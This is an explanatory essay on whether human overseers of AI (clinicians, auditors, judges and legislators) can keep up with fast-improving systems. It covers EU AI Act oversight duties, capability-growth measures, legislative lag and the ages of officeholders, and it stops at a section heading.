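# The age and skill gap between AI systems and the people who oversee them

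## What must a person be able to do to oversee an AI system?

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means watching the system or its maker, judging whether something is wrong, and having the power to correct it. A doctor does this when rejecting a diagnosis from an image-reading program, as does a parliamentary committee that questions a company about its chatbot and can then change the law. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, requires human oversight of every "high-risk" system, a class that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration.

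Such rules assume that the supervisor is able to oversee the system. AI systems change within months, while a physician or a judge may work for thirty or forty years after qualifying, and a statute may stay in force even longer. Some people attribute the resulting gap to age, others to training or the pace of lawmaking. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing clearly what an overseer must be able to do.

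An overseer's work depends on how closely they work with the AI system. Run-time oversight deals with single outputs while a system is in use, as when a doctor reviews an AI diagnosis. In institutional oversight, legislatures, courts, regulators and auditors oversee whole systems and companies. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* and observe that laws and policies increasingly require run-time oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into three layers: a real-time layer for single outputs, a systemic layer for patterns across many cases, and a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts.

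### One triage tool, four offices

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The tool takes each patient's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature and returns a score from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). A fast pulse makes the score more urgent. But some patients, many of them older, take beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, and their pulse can stay near normal even when they are bleeding internally or have a serious infection. The tool has no field for medication, so it rates some of these patients as less urgent than they are.

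If, for illustration, one patient in ten takes beta-blockers and the tool under-rates one in twenty of those, it under-rates one patient in 200 overall. A clinician who triages 20 patients a shift will meet the error about once in ten shifts. The clinician has a better view of that patient than anyone else will, can see that the patient is pale and sweating and has a list of pills in a coat pocket, and can change the score on the spot. But the pattern is hard for the clinician to notice, because one odd score every few weeks looks like chance. Gaube and colleagues likewise say of an AI tool that reads head scans that bias against a particular patient group is not visible in the individual case.

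An auditor, by contrast, looks across many patients. A hospital with 60,000 emergency visits a year will produce about 300 of these errors, enough for an auditor to find if the records include the score, the later diagnosis and the drug list. With only the tool's inputs and outputs, the auditor can't distinguish those 300 patients from others with a normal pulse. An auditor also tends to act through other people. In the head-scan example, senior clinicians and safety staff can restrict the tool, suspend it or demand retraining, and regulators can withdraw its certification.

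The judge meets the tool only if a patient or a family sues. The case then concerns one past event, and the judge must decide whether the tool was defective, whether the clinician should have overruled it, and whether the delay caused the harm. The judge relies on what the parties and their experts bring to court. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes some help that European courts will soon get from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective and caused the damage, unless the defendant shows otherwise. One such presumption covers cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This lightens the claimant's burden, but the judge still has to understand enough to decide whether the defendant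 has rebutted the presumption.

A legislator doesn't see the patient or the score, and may never see the tool. The legislator relies on testimony, lobbying and sometimes technology assessment, which is expert analysis of a technology's effects, written for a legislature by a body that does not sell the technology. Of the four, the legislator has the widest reach, since one clause could require every maker of triage tools to test them on patients who take common drugs. But legislation is slow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives a timeline that runs from the European Commission's proposal in 2021, through publication in July 2024 and amendment in 2026, to full effect in 2028. This kind of delay is called regulatory lag, the time between a change in a technology and the date when a rule addressing it applies.

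| Office | What the person sees | When the person acts | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | One patient and one score | Within minutes | That patient's priority |
| Auditor | Records of many patients | Weeks or months later | The hospital's or regulator's view of the tool, through findings |
| Judge | One claim, with documents and expert witnesses | Often years later | Who pays, and indirectly how other hospitals behave |
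| Legislator | Reports, testimony, public complaints | Over years, for all tools at once | The duties of makers, hospitals and regulators |

The oversight roles depend on each other. A clinician who corrects a score helps one patient, and reporting the correction also gives the auditor a lead. Gaube and colleagues include such hand-offs in their framework. When they applied it to an AI hiring system with two formally appointed overseers, they found that each might leave the problem to the other.

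### Fluency, subject expertise and oversight competence

People who worry that officials "do not understand AI" often treat several abilities as one. Fluency is working familiarity with current AI systems, gained by using or studying them. Subject expertise is knowledge of the field where the system is used, such as medicine, law or accounting. Oversight competence is the measured ability to notice when an AI system or its maker is wrong and to act on it.

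In the triage case, a person can easily have medical knowledge without knowing how AI systems fail, or the reverse. A young doctor who uses chatbots every day may know that AI systems make confident mistakes and still fail to connect a normal pulse with a beta-blocker. An emergency physician who has never opened a chatbot may spot the problem at once, because it is a pharmacology problem. A data analyst with no medical training might find, months later, that too many patients with low-urgency scores ended up in intensive care, but be unable to say why. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) allows for both doctors or judges who can assess an output on its merits and people trained to detect AI failures without expertise in the task.

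AI literacy is close to fluency but refers to the kind of knowledge taught in courses about what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to use them. It is the subject of Article 4 of the AI Act. Whether literacy or fluency makes a person competent to oversee an AI system is an empirical question, so we should not build an answer into the definitions.

Measuring competence requires counting both the errors a person misses and the correct outputs they wrongly overrule. An examiner could do this by showing a clinician 200 past cases, some with wrong scores. Both counts matter because a clinician who overrules every score catches every error but makes the tool pointless. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards, from lowest to highest: taking over when a system fails, picking out its individual errors, and "synergy", where the person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes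 when it is wrong, and the pair may do better than either alone.

### The conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed account of what an overseer needs. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and holds that an overseer is effective, meaning able to reduce risk reliably, if and only if four conditions are met.

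Causal power means that the overseer can take some action that would actually avert the harm. Watching is not enough, and neither is a "pseudo-option" such as a broken stop button. If a clinician can type in a new triage score but the bed-allocation software keeps using the old one, the clinician has no causal power. Epistemic access means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. This knowledge need not be perfect, only sufficient for the task.

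Self-control means that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Sleep deprivation removes it, and boredom can too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The last condition, fitting intentions, means that the person wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who supervises a university admissions system and marks down the applicants it ranked highly. A more common threat is a conflict of roles. The clinician at the triage desk has to question the tool and also keep the queue moving, and the hospital may reward only speed.

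Sterz and colleagues do not list competence as a separate condition. They reason that a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which the four conditions already cover. They add that an overseer without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective. Effectiveness therefore depends on both the person and the situation. For example, a physician who meets all four conditions at ten in the morning may no longer meet two of them at four the next morning.

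Causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, on the definition that Sterz and colleagues adopt (they warn against reading it as a legal one). A hospital therefore cannot make a clinician morally responsible merely by writing "overseer" in a job description. Gaube and colleagues describe how, when an organisation tries this, the overseer is given responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and everyone else has an illusion of control.

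The four conditions have a weakness in their vague wording, such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness on the grounds that a factory robot and an admissions system call for different knowledge, but they don't say how much is enough. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they break the work into questions that a hospital could answer. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information is available and whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer is able to act, which takes authority and willingness as well as skill, and whether the action is feasible in the circumstances.

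Asking these questions about the triage tool separates failures that look the same from outside. The drug list may be missing from the screen, or it may be in small type and go unread. The clinician may read it and still trust the score, may doubt the score but lack permission to change it, or may have permission but face four minutes of forms with a dozen people waiting. Training could help with the unread list and the misplaced trust, but a hospital that relies on training alone will still have the missing list, the locked score and the long forms.

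Even a well-placed overseer faces two hazards, automation bias and deskilling. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Reliable systems make this worse because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, it is rational to direct one's attention elsewhere when a tool is nearly always right. Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after a machine takes over part of the task. Gaube and colleagues call this a central dilemma because using the system can erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

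Developers often build AI systems to outperform the experts who then have to check them, an irony that Sterz and colleagues take from earlier critics of human oversight. A clinician can check a triage score against the patient, but nobody can check an output that way when it is beyond what any available expert could work out. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge, human or machine, evaluate the work of a more capable AI system.

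### What Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require

The AI Act covers the triage tool. Annex III, one of the Act's lists of high-risk uses, includes systems that triage emergency patients, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* briefing. The duties for that list were postponed and apply from December 2027. They fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it and in this case is the hospital.

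Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and the provider must supply it in a form that enables the appointed overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
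- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the article also bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

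Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that appoint the overseers. Their central duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to choose people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must tell patients that the system is being used on them. It must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. In the invented hospital, six months of logs would cover about 150 of the under-rated patients, a reasonable sample for an auditor. But if a family sued two years later, the hospital might already have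 deleted the logs a judge would need.

Most of Article 14's list corresponds to the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues match the powers to override and stop with causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart, since the law regulates conduct rather than motive. They also note that the list covers a system's output but not its input. This matters for the triage tool because a clinician could interpret the score perfectly without knowing that the tool ignores medication. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and representative, but only to the extent that they control those data, and the hospital did not design the form. The most useful remaining provision is the duty to make the system's limitations understandable, which would help if the provider knew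 about this limitation.

High-risk systems must have human oversight, but appointing an overseer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. Bauer, a compliance consultant, reads Article 14 as requiring a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present, and thinks this is difficult to enforce. A regulator can check that a hospital assigned and trained someone, but those steps are a poor guide to whether that person would catch a bad score, which is much harder to observe.

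Neither article specifies a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. For the triage tool, a checklist would confirm that the hospital has a named overseer, a training certificate and a written override procedure. An experiment would slip patients whose scores are known to be wrong into a realistic busy shift and count how many of the errors the clinician caught. Only the experiment measures oversight competence, and the hospital would have to repeat it whenever an update changed the kinds of mistake the tool makes.

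## How far do training and law run behind AI?

Courses and laws go out of date when AI systems change. How far they lag depends on how fast the systems improve, how often professions retrain their members, and how long legislators take to put a rule into effect.

### How fast AI systems improve

Some of the clearest evidence comes from tests that AI systems almost completely failed at first. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a setup that preserves its earlier reasoning.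 It also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, though *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that this also required a special setup.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, lasted a little longer. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article by henry (2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model's score as 98%. Epoch had revised the problems in the meantime, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but the revision can hardly account for such a large rise.

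A test like this stops being informative once models get everything right. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that should stay informative for longer. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "time horizon". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon means that the model has about an even chance on a task that would take a capable newcomer two hours, however long the model itself takes. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

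Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025 and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. They found the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suspected the pace had picked up in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a more recent doubling time of four months.

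Specialists have trouble keeping up too. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within two months, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too cautious. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR later warned that its older task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

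The trend's reliability is disputed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A deeper objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

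METR's staff have been working on this weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, and its new tasks include some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models still did better on these tasks than those of a year before, moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design.

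AI progress may also be accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of the AI company Anthropic. The assessment found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

This evidence supports a doubling time of between four and seven months for well-defined software tasks, but no precise figure for the messier work that most overseers deal with. Six months is a reasonable round number for an illustration.

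### How often the professions refresh their knowledge

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, described what medical schools should teach in *Tomorrow's Doctors* in 1993. It revised the document in 2003 and 2009 and published new *Outcomes for Graduates* in 2018. These updates came six to ten years apart, and a medical degree usually takes another five. A school can add a lecture on AI at any time, but slower schools don't have to until the regulator's list requires it.

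Requirements for people already in practice recur more often. British doctors normally revalidate every five years by showing that they are up to date and fit to practise. New York requires experienced lawyers to complete 24 hours of continuing education every two years, and California requires 25 hours every three years. Most of those hours can go to subjects unrelated to AI, so lawyers can meet the requirement without learning about it. The list of compulsory subjects also changes slowly. New York added an hour on cybersecurity and data protection in 2023, well after most law firms began keeping their files on networked computers.

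Professional guidance can move faster than training or law. The American Bar Association, the main association of US lawyers, issued its first formal ethics opinion on generative AI in July 2024, twenty months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But lawyers still have to read the opinion, and it doesn't require anyone to revisit the subject when the systems improve.

### A worked example

Suppose course content is L years old when it is taught, and people take a refresher every R years. Their knowledge ages from L years just after one refresher to L + R years just before the next, so its average age is L + R/2 years. If AI capability doubles every D years, it grows by a factor of 2^((L + R/2)/D) in that time.

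If people take a refresher every two years, as in New York, and the material is a year old when taught, their knowledge is on average two years old. If the length of tasks AI systems can manage doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 16 in two years. Someone taught that AI systems can manage tasks of about 30 minutes would typically be dealing with systems that manage eight-hour tasks. The factor rises from 4 just after a course to 64 just before the next.

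| Case | Average age of knowledge | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 year, R = 2 years, doubling every 6 months | 2 years | 16 |
| Same, doubling every 7 months | 2 years | about 11 |
| Same, doubling every 4 months | 2 years | 64 |
| Refresher every 5 years, doubling every 6 months | 3.5 years | 128 |
| Refresher every year, doubling every 6 months | 1.5 years | 8 |
| Refresher every 2 years with 3-month-old material, doubling every 6 months | 1.25 years | about 6 |

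In the last two rows, using material that is six months newer makes a person's knowledge six months fresher, while holding refreshers six months closer together makes it only three months fresher. A professional body with a limited budget may therefore do better to update its slides than to teach the old ones more often.

Knowledge about AI goes out of date at different rates, which the sum doesn't take into account. Automation bias was a hazard with the autopilots of the 1990s and still is with chatbots. An emergency physician who learned ten years ago that a score can't reflect information the tool never receives still knows the most important thing about the triage tool and beta-blockers. Knowledge of AI's current limits is what goes out of date. A course in the spring of 2026 could truthfully have taught that AI models fail at unfamiliar games that people find easy, but by September a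 student who repeated it would have been wrong.

A 16-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean a 16-fold increase in difficulty, let alone in the difficulty of oversight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how human time translates into difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Four doublings may mean a large or small change, depending on the task length at which they start.

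Many overseers supervise systems older than the best model on the market. A hospital may use the same version of its triage tool for two years, and a clinician who learned that version properly is still up to date. The newest models matter more to people who can't choose which AI they deal with. A judge may receive a brief drafted with last week's model, and a legislator has to write rules for models that don't exist yet.

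### The AI Act from proposal to application

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law was published in July 2024. METR researchers found that the length of task AI could manage doubled about every seven months during that period, which implies almost fiftyfold growth between proposal and publication. The Commission's draft mainly sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different jobs. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators then had to add a chapter on such models to a law designed mainly around specific uses.

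| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reach a provisional deal |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament endorses the amendment, then the Council adopts it |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
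| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for stand-alone systems, including the triage tool |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys |

The duties for stand-alone systems will therefore begin six years and seven months after the proposal, and those for products seven years and three months after it. The law's lag behind the technology itself is longer, because hospitals, banks and employers were already using AI to sort people before 2021.

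The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Shumaker's *EU AI Act* client alert describes as the first substantive change to the Act since its adoption. The most practical reason was that companies did not know how to comply. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for instance, but what that means for a given product is largely left to technical standards. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver those standards by spring 2025, and they missed the date. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses worried about the August 2026 start because standards and technical guidelines were lacking. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the delay as a way to give policymakers time to produce them. Many member states were also late in setting up enforcement. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026)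 counted official contact points for only eight of the 27 in March 2026.

The other reason was economic policy. The Council of the EU's statement on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which then held the Council's presidency. She called the amendment a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The statement traces the package to two reports on Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to EU leaders' 2024 call for a "simplification revolution". By that account, the AI Act was one of many laws the EU set out to simplify, along with rules on farming, chemicals and cars.

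### Is the lag due to ignorance?

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, popularised the term "pacing problem" for the widening gap between technology and law. In a 2011 volume, Marchant traced the gap to two causes, neither of which depends on lawmakers being old or badly informed. Many laws are based on a static view of the technology they govern, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them are getting slower.

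In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why acting sooner doesn't fully solve the problem. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily but can't foresee the harm. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. The AI Act has faced both sides of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. The 2021 draft came early enough to shape the market but missed general-purpose models, and the high-risk duties will take effect after hospitals and employers have already bought the systems.

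If Collingridge was right, some lag is worth having, because a legislature that waits learns something. The AI Act's dates allow a rough estimate of how much of its delay produced knowledge. Negotiation took about 39 of the 79 months between the proposal and December 2027. Legislators deliberately added a 24-month transition period, counted from the Act's entry into force in August 2024, so that companies and authorities could prepare. The postponement added another 16 months.

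Ignorance explains part of the 39 months, since the arrival of ChatGPT forced the negotiators to learn and redraft. But much of the argument was about interests. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most general models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising company in that market, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and officials there understood the technology well enough to see what the rules might cost. The history of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also suggests that ignorance of AI was only part of the reason for the delay. The GDPR took 76 months from its proposal in January 2012 to its application in May 2018, while the AI Act was on course to take 63 before the postponement.

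EU lawmaking can also be much quicker. The EU's digital Covid certificate, a technical system that had to work across 27 countries, went from proposal to application in under four months in 2021. The Digital Omnibus took eight months. The European Parliament said openly that the aim was to finish before the old duties began on 2 August 2026, and by the date Bauer gives, the amendment entered into force six days before that deadline. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, but from December 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal, it also bans AI systems that make nude images of real people without consent. Greater knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since the same members of Parliament and ministers decided both. Hardly anyone was willing to defend the "nudifier" apps, whereas the high-risk duties impose costs on thousands of ordinary businesses.

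In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the European Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay. The letter may have contributed, but the sequence doesn't prove it, because the missing standards would have been a problem anyway. Politics can also stop a rule altogether. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, then withdrew it in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

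Better-informed politicians could not have prevented most of the delay that did come from ignorance. Nobody had a settled way to measure whether a hiring system was accurate enough or a triage tool robust enough, and the engineers on the standards committees were struggling with it too. A parliament full of machine-learning researchers would have noticed earlier that the law didn't cover general-purpose models, but it would still have needed the standards, the transition period and a majority.

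### What existing law can do in the meantime

The dates of new statutes exaggerate the gap, because existing law also applies to new technology. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline refused the refund and argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay for negligent misrepresentation, a long-established legal ground. The tribunal could decide the case without an AI statute or any knowledge of how the chatbot worked, because it was enough that the airline had put false information on its own website and a customer had reasonably relied on it.

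Old law works well when a new tool causes a familiar harm, but less well when technology changes what the law's words cover. In *US federal judges discuss the intersection of emerging technology, AI*, LaCasse reports an example from Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Massachusetts. US law lets police use a pen register, a device that records the numbers a telephone dials, without a search warrant. Courts have since let police apply the same criteria to data from mobile-phone towers, which can reveal far more. Lawyers now argue over whether to keep stretching the old statute or ask for a new one. Burroughs says existing laws are "not keeping up, never have kept up and never will keep up".

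Burroughs may well be right, but the consequence is less serious than it sounds, because courts must decide the cases in front of them and often reach tolerable results by stretching old rules. But they can't act before anyone is hurt. A negligence claim over the triage tool would come after a patient had waited too long, whereas the AI Act's duties are meant to make the manufacturer test the tool before a hospital buys it. Postponing those duties therefore does the most harm to prevention.

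### Rules that can change faster

Legislators can also plan for rules to become outdated. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so legislators have to review the rule to keep it. This works badly when the legislature is deadlocked, because a rule that most people want can lapse through inaction. A sunset clause also gives companies a reason to wait to see whether the rule is renewed instead of complying.

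Delegated powers let an agency change the details of a law without a new statute. The AI Act already has several. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, and it can move the threshold of training computation above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Parliament or the Council can veto either change. The Digital Omnibus went further by letting the Commission limit the Act's application where the law for a particular sector, such as medical devices, already has similar AI requirements. Delegated powers make updates faster, but an agency can also use them to loosen rules with little public debate, and the companies concerned will follow the details more closely than the public does.

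A legislature can even make a start date adaptive. When the Commission proposed the postponement, it wanted the high-risk duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council of the EU preferred what the Council calls "a fixed timeline". A movable date would have suited the technology better, but a fixed one lets a hospital plan its budget and removes the temptation for industry to slow down the committees on which the date would depend.

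The most developed adaptive rule in medicine is the predetermined change control plan. The maker of an AI-based medical device in the United States ordinarily needs new approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any significant change. To avoid this, the maker can include a plan in its original application that describes which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can later make those changes without applying again. Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to accept such plans in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-based devices two years later.

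With such a plan, the maker of the triage tool could retrain it every six months on recent patients, provided that each new version passed the tests written into the plan. One of those tests might cover patients on beta-blockers. But a plan covers only the changes its maker foresaw, and a maker that had never thought of beta-blockers would not have written that test. Retraining twice a year also means that the tool's errors may change twice a year, so a rule that helps the law keep up with the tool can make it harder for triage staff to do the same. Clear notices about what each update changed would help if staff read them during a busy shift.

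### Slowing AI down

All these remedies try to speed up training and law. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, focused instead on the speed of AI development. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed more specific legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies, and the government could block dangerous training runs. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Several bills now before Congress would give the government comparable powers. David Sacks, an adviser to President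 Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since the largest companies can most easily meet such requirements, but it doesn't settle whether the requirements would work.

A slowdown could make training go out of date more slowly. In the worked example, if one 90-day wait a year stopped all progress while it lasted, two doublings would take about fifteen months instead of a year. Two-year-old knowledge would then be out of date by a factor of about 9 instead of 16. This is the most favourable case, because companies would carry on with other research during the wait and competitors abroad might not wait at all.

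Anthropic voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks while continuing its smaller-scale research. In December 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate does not cover the legislation Amodei wants, which would also bind Anthropic's American competitors. To reduce the factor in the example from 16 to 4 by slowing AI alone, governments would have to lengthen the doubling time from six months to a year and keep it there. A professional body could get the same result by halving the average age of what it teaches, for instance with six-month-old material and a refresher every year.

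## Is age the cause of the gap?

Age is a plausible cause of the gap, and voters and politicians often blame it. Many overseers finished their training before the web existed. Surveys also show that older people use AI less, though using AI less doesn't necessarily make someone worse at overseeing it.

### How old the overseers are

When the current US Congress opened in January 2025, representatives were 57.9 years old on average and senators 63.9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). Political Wire's *The Senate’s Average Age Barely Budges* (2026) quotes a New York Times finding that the Senate will be less than a year younger after the November 2026 elections than it was at the start of this Congress.

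Members of the British House of Commons are about ten years younger than US representatives. Those elected in 2024 averaged about 48, by the UK Parliament's estimate. The House of Lords, where most members sit for life, is much older. If nobody joined or left, 42% of its life peers would be 80 or over when the current parliament ends in 2029, according to figures in Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a mandatory retirement age* (2026). Upper chambers are older in most of the world. *Youth participation in national parliaments* (Joshi, 2026), which covered 210 chambers for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, found that 21.4% of members of single and lower chambers were 40 or under, compared with 6.3% of members of upper chambers.

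The median age of US federal judges recently reached 70 for the first time, according to Maryland Today's *America's Graying Judiciary*. That figure almost certainly includes semi-retired judges who still hear cases. Doctors are younger. In 2024 the Association of American Medical Colleges reported that 20% of practising US physicians were 65 or older and another 22% were 55 to 64. The median age of US accountants and auditors is in the early to mid-forties, according to US labour statistics, which is close to the median for the whole workforce. If age were the main obstacle to overseeing AI, auditors should have much less trouble than judges.

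### Seniority and life tenure

James Curry, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, explains in Roll Call's *Congress’ wide age gap comes into focus* (2026) that members of Congress who stay longer are more likely to become committee chairs or party leaders, which gives them a reason to keep running. Charles Grassley, who was born in 1933 and first won a seat in 1974, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Republicans limit their committee chairs to six years, but their successors are usually long-serving members too.

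However, long careers are not the main reason senators are old. Baby Boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, held 61 of the 100 Senate seats in 2025, while earlier generations had held 40 to 48 at the same age. In *Gen X and the Senate's Delayed Handoff*, Timm (2026) attributes this more to the number of Boomers who arrived late than to unusually long service. The Congressional Research Service figures fit that account, since senators newly elected in 2024 were 55 on average when they took their seats.

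Federal judges hold office "during good behavior", which in practice lets them serve for as long as they choose. The Federal Judicial Center's *Demography of Article III Judges, 1789-2020* links their rising average age to later appointment and longer lives. From the age of 65, judges with enough years of service can take "senior status", which lets them keep hearing cases while the president appoints a successor. Many don't take it. At the start of the current administration, the *Senior Status Tracker*, run by the legal commentary site Balls & Strikes, counted more than 250 judges who would qualify by the end of 2028 but had not announced plans to take senior status.

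Federal law limits the age of chief judges, even though federal judges have life tenure. A judge must be under 65 to become chief judge of a district or circuit, and normally has to give up the post at 70. This limit matters little for AI, because chief judges mostly handle administration, and each judge decides what evidence to admit in their own cases.

### AI use and digital skill by age

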